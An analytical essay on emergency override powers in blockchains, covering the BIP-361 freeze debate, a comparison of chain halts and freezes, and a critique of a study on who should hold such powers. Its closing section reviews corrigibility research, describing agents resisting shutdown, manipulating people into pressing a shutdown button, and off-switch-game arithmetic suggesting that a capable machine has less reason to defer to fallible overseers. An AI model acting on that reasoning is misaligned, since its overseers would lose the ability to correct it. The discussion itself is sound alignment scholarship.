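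An attacker must start from the public key. Bitcoin's earliest addresses put it on the ledger. Later ones record only a hash, a cryptographic fingerprint from which nobody can work out the key, so the key stays hidden until the owner first spends from the address. If the owner then reuses the address, any coins there are exposed. Taproot, an address type introduced in 2021, again shows a public key from the start, as Basis Desk's *P2TR vs Legacy Addresses in Bitcoin Quantum Debate* (2026) explains.

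Coins with hidden public keys are also at some risk when spent, because spending reveals the key and the payment then waits some minutes for a miner to include it in a block. A thief who could work out the private key in that time could send a rival payment with a higher fee.

Lopp, Papathanasiou and colleagues' *Post Quantum Migration and Legacy Signature Sunset* (2026), a proposal known as BIP-361, gives the best current estimate of the exposure. It reports that over 34% of all bitcoins had a visible public key on 1 March 2026. Of the roughly 20 million coins in existence, that is about 6.8 million, worth about $300 billion at early December prices. EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Developers Target End of January 2027 for Quantum-Resistant Proposals* (2026) attributes an estimated 1.1 million of the exposed coins to Nakamoto, who has never moved them.

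The roughly 6 million vulnerable coins include those at reused addresses and Taproot addresses. Many of those coins' owners are active and could move them at any time, so Roberts's description of the total as belonging to Nakamoto and other early owners is misleading. The difficult cases are owners who have died, lost their keys or stopped paying attention, and nobody knows how many coins they hold.

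### New addresses, and a deadline for the old ones

The least controversial remedy is a new type of address with post-quantum signatures, which rest on mathematics that quantum computers are not known to break. Owners could move their coins there whenever they liked. An earlier proposal, BIP-360, would create a new address type but not the signatures. In *BIP draft* (2025), a review of what became BIP-361, a reviewer understood that another proposal was meant to specify the signatures and that BIP-360 was "still in flux".

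BIP-361 would add a deadline. It is a soft fork that could begin only after Bitcoin has a post-quantum signature scheme, and it has two phases:

- **Phase A** starts 160,000 blocks, or about three years, after activation. From then on nobody can send coins to an old type of address, though owners can still move coins out.
- **Phase B** starts two years later. An old signature is no longer enough to spend a coin, and the owner must also supply a proof that a quantum attacker could not produce.

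The proposed terms have softened. In *A Post Quantum Migration Proposal*, Lopp (2025) warned people who failed to upgrade that "you will certainly lose access to your funds". According to BeInCrypto's *BIP-361 Wants to Turn Quantum Security Into a Private Incentive*, the plan had three phases in April 2026 and would still have made unmoved coins unspendable within five years. By June the warning had become "additional friction to access your funds".

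Live Bitcoin News' *Your Bitcoin Could Be Frozen. BIP-361 Just Made That Conversation Official* (2026) reported that editors added BIP-361 to the official collection of proposals on 15 April. This gave the proposal a number and a place for discussion, but it is still a draft and being added did not mean it was approved.

### How an owner could prove title

The extra proof relies on something the owner knows and the attacker doesn't. Since 2012 most new wallets have used the BIP-32 standard to generate all their keys from a single secret, called a seed. Some of the steps from the seed to a key work in only one direction, so an attacker who calculates a private key from its public key can't work back to the secret that produced it.

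The owner must show that they know the secret without giving it away. One method is a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces anyone who checks it that the owner knows the secret but reveals nothing else. Another method, which takes less computation, has two steps. The owner publishes a fingerprint of the proof and the intended payment, waits until the fingerprint is in the ledger, and then reveals the proof. A thief who copies the proof at that point can't use it, because the ledger has no earlier fingerprint that matches the thief's payment.

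The two-step method can also protect coins at a hashed address that nobody has spent from, because the public key is itself still a secret there. Coverage would therefore depend on the kind of address and wallet:

| Where the coins are | Is the public key visible? | Could the owner prove title? |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest addresses | Yes, from the start | No known method |
| Hashed address, never spent from | No | Yes |
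| Hashed address, used again | Yes | Yes, if a suitable BIP-32 wallet made the key |
| Taproot | Yes, from the start | Yes, if a suitable BIP-32 wallet made the key |

The coins attributed to Nakamoto are in the first row. For such coins, Lopp and colleagues support a separate idea called Hourglass, which would let people keep spending them with old signatures but limit how fast. This is in tension with the rest of their proposal, where they object to "throttled theft" because rival thieves would bid up fees for the limited space and miners would end up with much of the money. Hourglass would at least give a living owner some chance to move the coins and spread any sell-off over a longer time.

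### Confiscation, or a prize for the first thief

Opponents of a deadline say it is confiscation, whatever its proponents call it. Bitcoin promised that whoever holds the key controls the coins, without having to follow the news or upgrade by a certain date. Someone in prison, or an heir who finds a key in 2040, would have broken no rule by missing the deadline. EconoTimes' *AnchorWatch CEO Opposes Freezing Satoshi-Linked Bitcoin During Quantum Upgrade Debate* (2026) reports that AnchorWatch's head, Rob Hamilton, wants Nakamoto's coins left alone for as long as it takes to develop new addresses.

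Lopp and colleagues answer that leaving the coins alone means giving them to whoever breaks the keys first. They quote Nakamoto's remark that lost coins make everyone else's worth slightly more, like a donation, and conclude that taking coins with a quantum computer would be theft from everyone. They expect a thief either to try to go unnoticed or to be a hostile state that wants to destroy Bitcoin rather than profit from it.

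The disagreement depends partly on numbers that nobody has. Let q be the chance that somebody breaks the signature scheme, V the value of frozen coins whose owners could otherwise have spent them, and D what all other holders would lose if thieves took and sold the exposed coins. A freeze costs V for certain, while doing nothing costs V + D with probability q. The freeze is better if

q × D > (1 − q) × V

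D has to be more than nine times V if q is 10%, but only larger than V if q is 50%. Coins whose owners died without leaving a key don't count towards V, because freezing them takes nothing from anyone who could have used them. Proofs of title reduce V further, which is why the softer version of BIP-361 is easier to defend than the original. But the formula leaves out the trust Bitcoin would lose by freezing anyone's coins, which many opponents consider the greatest harm.

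### Two lessons from The DAO

On 14 April 2026, the day before BIP-361 entered the collection, two developers argued about this on Bitcoin's development mailing list. Aronesty (2026), in *Deactivating ECDSA/Schnorr*, wrote that nobody should seriously discuss switching off the old signatures, and that people should get new tools and choose whether to use them. He thought the only way to convince independent people that their encryption was broken was to break it, and he accepted that Nakamoto's coins might become the prize for building the first powerful quantum computer.

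A developer who writes as conduition replied that Bitcoin should learn from Ethereum's response to the DAO theft "and make the same choice the ETH devs did: intervene." Conduition argued that Ethereum prospered and Ethereum Classic declined because users prefer technology whose developers try to protect them from theft. Classic's decline is weak evidence for that, because Classic began with far fewer resources than Ethereum. Conduition also believed, with an explicit caveat about sources, that a third of all ether had been at risk, but the figure was about 14%.

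Aronesty drew the opposite lesson from the same event. "It was wrong to claw-back those funds," he wrote, because outsiders could not know whether somebody had paid for access and the theft was staged. There is no evidence of that in the DAO case, where the exploit was visible on the ledger. The objection is much stronger for Bitcoin, because a thief who has worked out a private key produces the same signature as the owner. A theft would look exactly like an ordinary payment, and a community that tried to reverse it would have to decide which person to believe.

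Unlike Ethereum's community, Bitcoin's has a reason to decide before a theft happens. Ethereum's developers could see which accounts held the stolen money and move it back. Bitcoin's community could stop old signatures from working before a theft, but afterwards it would have no reliable way to tell which payments to undo.

Deciding early also allows a fairer rule than the 2016 fork, which named particular accounts. BIP-361 would apply to every old signature, with five years' notice, though the largest known holder affected is clearly Nakamoto. But dissenters would find it harder to leave than they did in 2016. Under a soft fork, old software keeps following the majority's chain, so people who rejected the freeze would have to write and install their own software to split off.

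### The warnings of December 2026

Until late 2026, both sides mostly assumed that the danger would come from quantum computers, whose progress they could follow for years. On 2 December, the NSA and two other US bodies announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. The three bodies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" but urged industry to upgrade quickly. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that the NSA, in a separate notice, told operators of classified and military networks to speed up their move to post-quantum methods.

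Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed on 5 December that the discoveries were theirs. In a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), they wrote that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards and are not an immediate threat to the public. The companies are keeping their methods secret and plan to move their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027.

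None of these bodies has named an affected algorithm. NIST (2026), which sets civilian standards, also named none when it urged organizations to hurry. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, collected what well-placed people were saying instead:

- Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, said the company had been briefed and advised people to assume that elliptic curves and RSA, another common scheme, were affected.
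- The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda inferred from the NSA's guidance that an ordinary computer might be able to attack widely used 256-bit elliptic curves.
- The security writer Bruce Schneier had heard from a source he trusted that one of these curves, P-256, was broken, but cautioned that cryptographers use that word differently from most people.

Bitcoin uses another 256-bit curve, secp256k1, and an attack on P-256 might or might not work on it. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that the companies have not said whether the mathematics behind Bitcoin's signatures is affected. So AI models have found real weaknesses in cryptography that people use, but the claim that they can break Bitcoin is a rumour.

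*Bitcoin Slides 15% on Quantum Warnings, Then Recovers $2,000* (Halvorsen, 2026) reports that Bitcoin fell about 15% on 3 December, to roughly $50,910. By 7 December it was at about $46,500, down 20% in a week, though *Bitcoin Has Collapsed Spectacularly as Fear Spreads of AI Cracking Its Cryptography* (Tangermann, 2026) points out that it had been weak since September. Lopp and colleagues had predicted that merely knowing an attack was possible would damage faith in the network. The fall supports that prediction, since nobody is known to have stolen any coins this way.

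On 3 December nine Bitcoin developers made post-quantum signatures their top priority. In *Joint statement on post-quantum signature prioritization*, Poinsot, Fields and colleagues (2026) promised proposals by the end of January 2027, including a signature scheme and at least one new type of address. They knew of no concrete attack and had no inside information. They promised only drafts, although Roberts wrote that they were rushing to provide the new features by that date. Adoption will depend on Bitcoin's users. The developers did not mention freezing coins.

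### Whether to wait for proof

Conduition expected that many people would accept a freeze only after somebody had shown that the signatures could be broken, and suggested building that condition into the rules. The software could check for a canary, an event that would be practically impossible unless the signatures could be broken, such as a valid signature for a public key whose private key nobody has ever known. In the formula, the canary raises q almost to 1 before anyone loses access to their coins. It would also meet Aronesty's demand for a demonstration.

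Conduition recognized that a thief has no reason to trigger the canary. Someone who could forge signatures might quietly take coins from forgotten addresses for months. Conduition would therefore let miners with a majority of the computing power start the freeze without waiting for the canary. This would cover thefts that didn't trigger the canary, but it would also let miners decide that an emergency exists. Opponents would presumably trust them with that power no more than Yago trusted Ethereum's miners in 2016.

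The December disclosures make waiting look riskier. Conduition had written that the threat to Bitcoin could be seen coming "from years away", which is roughly true of quantum computers but not of a mathematical discovery. Two companies found weaknesses and told the government before the public knew, and someone less scrupulous might tell nobody.

BIP-361's timetable also looks slow. If Bitcoin adopted post-quantum signatures at the start of 2028 and BIP-361 took effect the same day, old signatures would keep working until 2033. Lopp and colleagues themselves cite estimates that a capable quantum computer could arrive between 2027 and 2030. An earlier deadline would protect more coins from thieves but would shut out more owners who had not heard about it or could not upgrade in time.

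Roberts imagines an elected emergency council of developers, exchanges, miners and banks that would settle on a soft fork, but admits that Bitcoin has no recognized leaders. The council could only recommend software, because each operator would still decide whether to install it. If operators can't agree, the old rules stay in force. That left the disputed ether locked in the Parity affair, but exposed bitcoins will stay where they are only until someone learns to forge their owners' signatures.

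## What the cases show when they are compared

The cases differ in almost everything that could affect the outcome, including the sum at stake, the thief's speed and who could act. In the table, "none known" means that no rule published beforehand seems to have given anyone the power to override the system.

| Case | Who acted | How soon | How widely | Declared beforehand? | What they saved | Who bore the side effects |
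|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin, 2010 | Developers, miners | Within a day | Whole chain | No | All forged coins cancelled | Miners on the discarded branch |
| The DAO, 2016 | Developers, miners | 33 days | Listed contracts | No | 12 million ether | Users whose payments strangers copied between chains |
| Parity, 2017 | Nobody | – | – | No | Nothing | – |
| Bybit, 2025 | Nobody on Ethereum | – | – | No | Nothing | – |
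| THORChain, 2025 | Node operators | Days | Ether trading | Yes | Nothing known | Ether traders |
| Sui, 2025 | Validators | Quick freeze, vote closed after 7 days | Two accounts | In the code, little known | $162 million of $223 million | Nobody directly |
| Balancer's newer pools, 2025 | Automatic controls | 21 minutes after the first alert | Some pools | Yes, with an end date | Up to $19.3 million | Traders in those pools |
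| Berachain, 2025 | Validators | About 2 hours | Whole chain | None known | $12.8 million | Every user |
| Sonic, 2025 | Sonic Labs | Within 2 hours | Suspect accounts | None known | About a fifth of under $4 million | Nobody known |
| StakeWise, 2025 | Seven keyholders | Same day | Thief's tokens | In the code, little known | $20.7 million | Nobody directly |
| Gnosis Chain, 2025 | Bridge board, validators | 49 days to the fork | Bridges, then one thief's coins | Bridge powers only | $9.4 million | Users whose tokens could not leave |
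| Flow, 2025 | Validators, a council | Almost 6 hours to the halt | Whole chain, then 1,060 accounts | None known | Over 99% of counterfeits destroyed | Every user, then traders with blocked accounts |
| Arbitrum, April 2026 | Elected council | Over 2 days | One account | Yes | $71 million of $292 million | Theft victims, delayed by a court claim |
| Harmony, August 2026 | Validators | 5 to 6 days | Whole chain | None known | Forged coins cancelled | Senders of 109,126 ordinary transactions |
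| Cronos, August 2026 | Validators | 103 minutes to the halt | Whole chain | None known | $111.2 million of $120.4 million | Everyone who traded in the lost two hours |
| Zano, September 2026 | The chain's operators | About a month | Whole chain | None known | Unauthorized coins cancelled | Anyone paid in that month |
| Arbitrum, October 2026 | Elected council | Within about a day | One account | Yes | $30 million of $6.3 billion | Nobody known |

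Acting quickly mattered less than acting before the thief could leave. Ethereum's 33 days were soon enough, and Sonic's two hours were not.

Whenever validators halted or rewound a whole chain, people with no connection to the theft or forgery lost access or payments. Actions against named accounts mostly spared such people, although Flow temporarily blocked many innocent traders.

The declared powers in these cases (THORChain's operators, Balancer's controls and Arbitrum's council) saved only part of the money or none, while several improvised overrides recovered everything. This comparison may be misleading, because improvised rescues become famous when they work, and a failed attempt to organize one may leave little record. Answering this question would take a larger sample that doesn't depend on which cases became famous.

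### Five widths and three kinds of authority

The fullest attempt is by Elem and Talmon, who sort overrides by how much they affect and by who can order them. They distinguish five widths, which they call scopes:

- **Network:** everyone on a blockchain, as in Berachain's halt.
- **Asset:** one token, wherever people hold it.
- **Protocol:** one application, such as a lending market.
- **Module:** one feature of an application, such as new loans.
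- **Account:** particular addresses.

Each scope can be paired with any of three kinds of authority, making a grid of fifteen cells. A "signer set" is a group of keyholders who can act immediately. Liqwid, a lending service, gave its core team a switch that needed only one signature and could stop its markets within 5 to 15 minutes if price data failed. A "delegated body" is a council with a mandate and usually a duty to report. When thieves attacked the lender Radiant Capital in October 2024, its council paused lending on three blockchains in just under two hours. A "governance process" is a formal vote or a broad agreement, such as the one behind Ethereum's 2016 fork. The study compares the three to oligarchy, representative democracy and direct democracy, and draws on the literature on emergency powers in constitutional states.

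The boundaries between the groups are not always clear. StakeWise's seven keyholders count as a delegated body, while the validators who halted Berachain count as a signer set. Ethereum's miners and developers count as a governance process, though they had no formal procedure.

### What the study counted

Elem and Talmon collected 705 incidents from 2016 to 2026. They set aside 10 economic collapses, such as that of the Terra currency, and 94 other cases in which an emergency power could not have helped. That left 601 technical exploits, with losses of $9.60 billion. Somebody used an emergency power in 130 of them. Those 130 were 22% of the exploits but accounted for $7.51 billion, or 78%, of the losses, so people seem to intervene mainly in the largest cases.

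The detailed results come from 52 interventions whose timing and outcome the researchers could verify:

| Who could act | Cases | Typical containment time | Average success | Money protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyholders | 38 | About 30 minutes | 38.0% | $0.55 billion |
| Delegated body | 9 | 60 to 90 minutes | 54.4% | $0.88 billion |
| Vote or community process | 5 | Days to weeks | 87.8% | $0.17 billion |

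The times are medians, and their order is as expected, since a few people can agree faster than thousands. But they are measured from the first credible alert, so they leave out the time before anyone notices the theft. The 2022 Ronin bridge theft went unnoticed for six days, and a thirty-minute response after that would not have saved much. A council does not guarantee a quick response either, since Arbitrum's took more than two days in April 2026.

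The success rates seem to measure the share of the threatened money that an intervention secured. Sui scores 73%, for example, which matches $162 million out of $223 million. The rates rise as the response gets slower, which Elem and Talmon call a paradox. They explain it by the kind of work each group does. Keyholders respond first, often while money is still leaving, whereas votes mostly decide what happens to money already secured. They conclude that communities should use small groups to stop a theft and votes to settle larger questions, and regard delegated bodies as the "sweet spot" between the two.

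The evidence for that sweet spot is thin. If two of the nine delegated cases were complete successes that belonged with the keyholders instead, both groups would average about 41%. Such a change is plausible, because Elem and Talmon had already moved two cases out of the voting group when they revised the paper. Much of the $0.88 billion may also come from one incident. The study lists the 2021 Poly Network theft under delegated bodies, and in that case the thief returned $611 million. If the total includes that sum, most of the money that councils "protected" came back because the thief decided to return it.

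### Five cases behind 87.8%

The highest success rate is the average of only five scores:

| Case | Score | What held the money before the vote or fork |
|---|---|---|
| The DAO fork | 100% | The fund's own waiting period |
| Gnosis Chain fork | 100% | A soft fork that blocked the thief |
| Sui's recovery of the Cetus money | 73% | A freeze by validators |
| VeChain's blocklist | 66% | A block imposed by approved validators |
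| MakerDAO's vote of March 2023 | 100% | Nothing, as this was not a theft |

MakerDAO, which issues a stablecoin, voted to restrict exchanges with another stablecoin that had lost its peg to the dollar. In the other four cases, the thief could no longer move the money when the community made its final decision. A community in that position is almost certain to secure the money unless it decides not to. The 87.8% figure is therefore weak evidence that a vote could stop a theft in progress, and Elem and Talmon themselves warn against reading it that way.

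The average also leaves out communities that considered an override but never carried one out. Parity's users recovered nothing, and Bybit recovered nothing from Ethereum. Counting both cases as zeros would lower the average for votes to about 63%. The other groups' averages may be too high for the same reason, since the 52 interventions would also leave out cases where keyholders failed to act.

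Even the total of $0.17 billion looks too low. Sui and Gnosis Chain alone account for about $171 million, and Ethereum recovered another $50 million in 2016.

### Narrow interventions and broad ones

Elem and Talmon also compared interventions that affected accounts or single features with those that affected whole applications or blockchains. The narrow ones secured 43.5% of the money on average and the broad ones 40.4%. The medians were much lower, at 25.8% and 10.0%, because a few large successes pull up both averages. Narrow interventions were also slightly faster, with a median of 90 minutes against 114.

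This is encouraging for anyone who wants to stop a thief without stopping other users. But people choose broad measures partly because narrow ones won't work, as Harmony did once its forged coins had spread. A narrow measure might have done badly there, so the success of narrow measures in easier cases wouldn't help Harmony's validators.

The comparison treats broader actions as disturbing more people, which they usually do. But it doesn't measure harm to bystanders, so a designer can't use it to estimate how much worse a halt would be than a freeze.

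### The formula

Elem and Talmon turn these considerations into a formula for choosing who should have emergency powers:

Expected cost = C + Σ p × (T × d + B)

C is the ongoing loss of trust caused by the power's existence. The sum covers every kind of harm the designers foresee. For each kind, p is its probability, d is the damage it does per minute, T is the time needed to contain it, and B is the disruption the intervention causes everyone else. A designer calculates the total for each arrangement and picks the one with the lowest.

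In this invented example, a lending application holds $100 million and has a 10% chance of a theft in the coming year. A fast thief would take $2 million a minute and a slow one $0.2 million a minute. Any intervention causes $1 million of disruption. Keyholders need 30 minutes to act, a council 75 minutes and a vote seven days. Amounts in the table are in millions of dollars.

| Who can act | Standing cost | Expected cost, fast theft, no cap | Fast theft, capped | Slow theft, capped |
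|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyholders | 5 | 11.1 | 11.1 | 5.7 |
| Council | 2 | 17.1 | 12.1 | 3.6 |
| Voters | 0.5 | 2,016.6 | 10.6 | 10.6 |

For keyholders facing the fast thief, the calculation is 5 + 0.1 × (30 × 2 + 1) = 11.1. For voters, the formula gives an impossible result. Seven days is 10,080 minutes, which means a loss of more than $20 billion from an application that holds $100 million. The loss can't exceed V, the money within the thief's reach, so the formula should use the smaller of T × d and V in place of T × d.

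With that cap, the ranking for the fast theft changes. The council acts after the money has gone, so it saves nothing for its standing cost. Keyholders would save $40 million, but at a probability of 10% the expected saving is $4 million, less than their extra standing cost of $4.5 million. Leaving it to voters, who would also save nothing, is now the cheapest choice. The council is best against the slow thief. The right arrangement therefore depends on how fast thieves are likely to work and on small differences in standing cost.

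Assuming a constant rate of damage is often unrealistic, even with a cap, because many exploits take everything in one transaction. Responders then have to stop the thief from moving the money out, as on Sui, and the relevant rate is how quickly it leaves.

The formula also treats disruption as a single shock that does not grow with time. Elem and Talmon argue that a three-hour pause is not three times as disruptive as a one-hour pause. That may be right for short pauses, but their suggested estimate of B is one minute's share of daily trading, adjusted for the width of the action and the community's culture. By that estimate, before the adjustment for culture, a complete halt of a blockchain with $144 million of daily trading would cost $100,000, whether it lasted ten minutes or the roughly nine hours that Cronos was down. The longer halt would probably be worse for people who needed to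 repay a loan during it.

### A statistical test read backwards

Elem and Talmon argue that emergency powers are mainly worth having against rare, enormous thefts. Fewer than 50 incidents caused about 80% of the losses they studied. They also report that the losses follow a power law, a distribution in which very large values are much more common than under a bell curve. As support, they cite a goodness-of-fit test with a p-value below 0.001.

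In most research a small p-value is good news for the researcher, because it counts against the dull explanation that nothing is going on. In a goodness-of-fit test, the hypothesis under test is normally the fitted curve itself. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (2007), a guide to testing such claims, sets out the procedure:

1. Fit a power law to the data and measure the largest gap between the two.
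2. Generate many artificial data sets that really do follow the fitted law.
3. Fit a power law to each artificial set and measure its gap in the same way.
4. Count how often the artificial gap is larger than the real one. That share is the p-value.

The smaller p is, the less often data from a true power law would fit this badly by chance. The guide's threshold for ruling out a power law is a p of 0.1 or less, so a value below 0.001, read in the usual way, is strong evidence against the claim that the paper uses it to support. The largest gap was 0.150, so at some loss size the curve is off by 15 percentage points on the share of losses below that size.

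The practical advice still holds, because the concentration of losses was counted directly and distributions other than a power law can also produce it. But designers should not use the fitted curve to predict how large the next theft will be. With the reported exponent of about 1.33, the cost formula would also give infinite expected damage unless something capped the losses, because a power law with an exponent of 2 or less, in the guide's notation, has no finite average.

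### How the study estimates lost trust

The standing cost decided the worked example, and it is the quantity that Elem and Talmon know least about. They define it as

C = market value × discount rate × (1 − s)

where the discount rate is the fraction of the system's value that people take off because the power exists, and s is the community's attitude on a scale from −1 to +1. For a system worth $1 billion with a discount rate of 1%, the cost is $8 million if s is 0.2 and $12 million if s is −0.2. The discount rate matters most here, and the paper has no measurement of it.

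The paper measures s from 271 forum and Twitter posts. A program called VADER scored their tone, mainly by looking up words in a list. The overall score was +0.028, and the paper presents this as a sign that communities tend to accept interventions. That figure is the average of ten group averages, so three posts about Gnosis Chain count as much as fifty about emergency pauses in general. If every post counts equally, the score is about +0.007. Both scores are too close to zero to show approval or disapproval.

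The tone of forum posts is also a poor guide to whether people approve of a freeze. Someone who supports the freeze and is furious at the thief may use more angry words than someone who calmly opposes it. People who left because of the power to override the system, or never joined, are unlikely to post in the forum at all.

The study never measured the standing cost separately, so the posts cannot confirm the prediction that a friendlier community lowers it, although the paper concludes that they do. The formula assumes this link. Elem and Talmon concede much of this when they call the standing cost and the disruption "structured thinking tools", which designers cannot estimate with much confidence. The formula is helpful when used that way, because it makes people who want an emergency power state what they think its standing cost is.

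### Who has a freeze function

A power can reduce trust only if people know or suspect that it exists, and often they don't. Bybit's *Blockchain Freezing Exposed* (2025) reports the scan of 166 blockchains that Elem and Talmon cite. The exchange's security team tuned a prompt on Sui's code, had an AI model search the other blockchains for similar freeze functions, and checked the results by hand. Of the 16 working freeze functions, ten use a private list in the operators' files, five use a public list written into the software, and one, on the HECO chain, uses a smart contract that an administrator can update without anyone restarting their machines.

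Sui had its function from April 2023, but according to Bybit the public learned of it only when validators used it in May 2025. About six weeks later, Aptos, a blockchain that uses the same programming language, added a similar one. Aptos's developers evidently did not see the argument over Sui as a reason to avoid such powers.

The count of 16 is best read as a minimum. Bybit scanned Berachain, Flow and Sonic but put them on neither of its lists, though each blocked accounts in late 2025. It listed Arbitrum only among the 19 blockchains that might add a freeze, but five months later Arbitrum's council took ether out of an account. Bybit says it first missed the freeze function of a blockchain called Plume by searching only one of its two code collections, yet Plume is missing from the final lists too. Bybit looked mainly for ways to block a blockchain's own coin, so the scan did not cover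 issuers who can freeze their tokens.

Armin Reiter of A31 Labs raised a broader objection in Protos' *Bybit freeze exposé highlights decentralization transparency issues*. He said any blockchain can add a freeze, so the important question is whether its validators would accept one. Ethereum is on neither of the scan's lists, even though it forked in 2016. The scan counts tools that are ready to use, and these affect how fast people can act but don't determine whether they will.

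### VeChain's objection

VeChain, one of the 16, called the report "clickbait" and "factually incorrect". It told Protos that its software did not let anyone freeze funds unilaterally. It said the community had approved a one-time blocklist after a theft in 2019, and that validators could reject transactions only once governance had enabled the check. It also said that nobody had seized the coins or given them to anyone else.

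The company had described the same events differently at the time. CryptoSlate's *VeChain hack aftermath* quotes the company's December 2019 statement that approved validators had blocked 469 of the thief's addresses, "which froze about 727 million VETs" (VET is VeChain's coin). The company had released new software two days after the theft, and the validators then voted on the block. All coin holders got a vote only later, on whether to keep the block and destroy the coins.

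Making coins "immovable", as VeChain put it, is freezing them, whoever authorizes it. VeChain is right, though, that a validators' vote differs from a company acting alone, and a user might reasonably trust one more than the other. The sequence also matters for the study's results, because Elem and Talmon count VeChain among their five community decisions, while a limited group of approved validators stopped the thief. Some Reddit users quoted by CryptoSlate praised the response but worried that the same validators could one day block addresses "for the wrong reasons".

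### What prices and use can tell

If a power to override reduces trust, the loss should appear in prices or in how much people use the system. But overrides usually follow thefts, which lower prices on their own, so the two effects are hard to separate. Kitzler, Paquet-Clouston and Haslhofer (2025), in *The Economic Impact of DeFi Crime Events on Decentralized Autonomous Organizations (DAOs)*, compared the voting tokens of applications that had been attacked with similar tokens of applications that had not. Of 22 attacks between 2020 and 2022, 12 caused a significant fall in price, averaging about 14%. The total loss in market value was at least $1.3 billion, about three times what the criminals took directly.

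An override's effect has to be measured against what would have happened without it. If a token falls 10% after a theft and a freeze, the freeze may have reduced trust in the token, or it may have prevented a larger fall. *The Hidden Plumbing of Stablecoins* (2026) reports that ether fell about 30% within hours of the DAO theft, while BNB, the coin of BNB Chain, fell only about 3.5% in a day after a much larger forgery in 2022. BNB Chain's validators had quickly halted the chain, which may explain the smaller fall, but so may the differences between the networks. BNB Chain was established and had a large company behind it, while Ethereum was a year old in 2016.

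Research on ordinary forks and on concentrated power gives some indirect evidence:

- *The forking effect* (2023) studied 93 Bitcoin forks between 2014 and 2020 and found no effect on bitcoin's returns on the day. Prices did swing more widely, and continued to do so for three days. These forks did not rescue anyone, so they show only that a fork in itself need not lower a coin's price.
- *Decentralization illusion in Decentralized Finance* (2022) found that more concentrated voting power in MakerDAO went with more trading and larger transactions. Users there did not seem to avoid a system because a few people dominated it.
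- Kitzler and colleagues cite earlier work in which governance measures to improve security went with higher token prices.

None of this isolates how much a standing override power deters users, but it counts against the assumption that any concentration of power must drive them away. Some users may even prefer such a power. Elem and Talmon suggest that a blockchain for regulated institutions could be worth more with a strong emergency power than without one. Other users clearly do mind, as Aave's Marc Zeller did when he ruled out deploying on Sui. An average over both groups would be of little use to a designer who knows which group a system is for.

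A better test would look at moments when people learn about a power and no recent theft is also affecting prices and deposits. On 12 November 2025, Bybit (2025) announced "hidden" freeze functions on 16 blockchains at once. Researchers could compare prices and deposits on those blockchains with those on similar blockchains where Bybit found no such functions. They could also study the reverse case, StakeWise's vote to give up its power over osETH. Both cases would let researchers observe the discount rate instead of assuming it, though they would understate the cost if people had already read the code, and the StakeWise vote came only weeks after a theft.

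## Promises and stopping powers in deployed AI

Most people use AI models that run on the developer's own computers, so the developer can switch a model off for everyone, or replace it overnight, without holding a vote. No council or group of validators in the blockchain cases could do this as easily. Users mostly know about this power, so people usually argue over whether a company will use it when stopping is expensive and its competitors carry on, and rarely over whether it exists. Some developers also release systems that nobody can switch off. Unlike a smart contract, an AI model may be able to detect that people intend to correct it and behave differently as a result.

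### Designing a machine to accept correction

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an AI system corrigible if it "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention". They expect a rational agent to resist such interventions by default, because it will achieve less of its original goal if it is switched off or given a different one.

It is hard to set the right reward for accepting shutdown. Suppose an agent expects a score of 10 for finishing its task and 0 if someone presses a shutdown button. It gains 10 by blocking the button. If the designers award 15 for being shut down, the agent gains by getting someone to press the button, perhaps by alarming them. The designers could instead award exactly what the agent would otherwise have expected, which here is 10. This method, called utility indifference, removes the agent's reason to interfere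 with the button but gives it no reason to repair a broken button or check that it received the right instruction.

Soares and colleagues also wanted the agent to pass the same behaviour on to any system it builds and any modified version of itself. No proposal they examined met all their requirements, and they called even this simple version of the problem "wide-open".

*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) proposes agents whose only final goal is to be shut down. Such an agent would have no lasting reason to gather power or protect itself. It could also act as a trip wire, because an agent that became capable enough to switch itself off would do so, and its developers would notice. The obvious danger, as in the example above, is that the agent manipulates people into pressing the button, but Goldstein and Robinson argue that designers can overcome this.

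### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2016) gives a machine a different reason to defer, its uncertainty about exactly what people want. In the game, a robot moves first and can act without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a human decide. The robot aims to maximize the human's utility but is unsure how much the human would value the action.

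*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) states this formally. The value of the action is a random variable U, which the human knows and the robot can only estimate. Switching off is worth 0. A human who judges perfectly will allow the action when U is positive and stop it when U is negative, so the robot's choices are worth:

- acting: E[U]
- switching off: 0
- deferring: E[max(U, 0)]

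Deferring replaces every bad outcome with zero and keeps every good one, so it can never be worth less than the other two.

Say an action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Deferring to a perfect overseer is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the overseer stops the action whenever it would do harm.

Now let the overseer make the wrong decision at rate e. The overseer then allows a good action with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so deferring is worth

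0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e

This falls to 2, the value of acting, when the overseer's error rate e is 0.4. Above that rate, oversight makes the outcome worse than no oversight.

The limit of 0.4 equals the robot's own chance of being wrong if it acts. When gains and losses are the same size, a robot that thinks its action is more likely to be good than bad should defer only to someone who is wrong less often than it would be.

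| Chance that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect overseer | Error rate at which deferring stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |

A more capable machine therefore has less reason to defer, at least on ordinary decisions, but more reason when the possible losses are large. If the bad outcome in the last row were −1,000 instead of −10, acting would be worth −0.1, and the robot should defer even to an overseer who was wrong almost half the time.

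### Objections to the model

The off-switch game assumes that the robot is trying to serve the human. That is a large assumption, because people need an off switch mainly in case the designers gave the machine the wrong goal. A machine maximizing something else will judge the action by its own goal, and it gains nothing by consulting a human who judges by a different one. The game explains why a well-designed machine would accept correction, but it doesn't show how to make a badly designed one do so.

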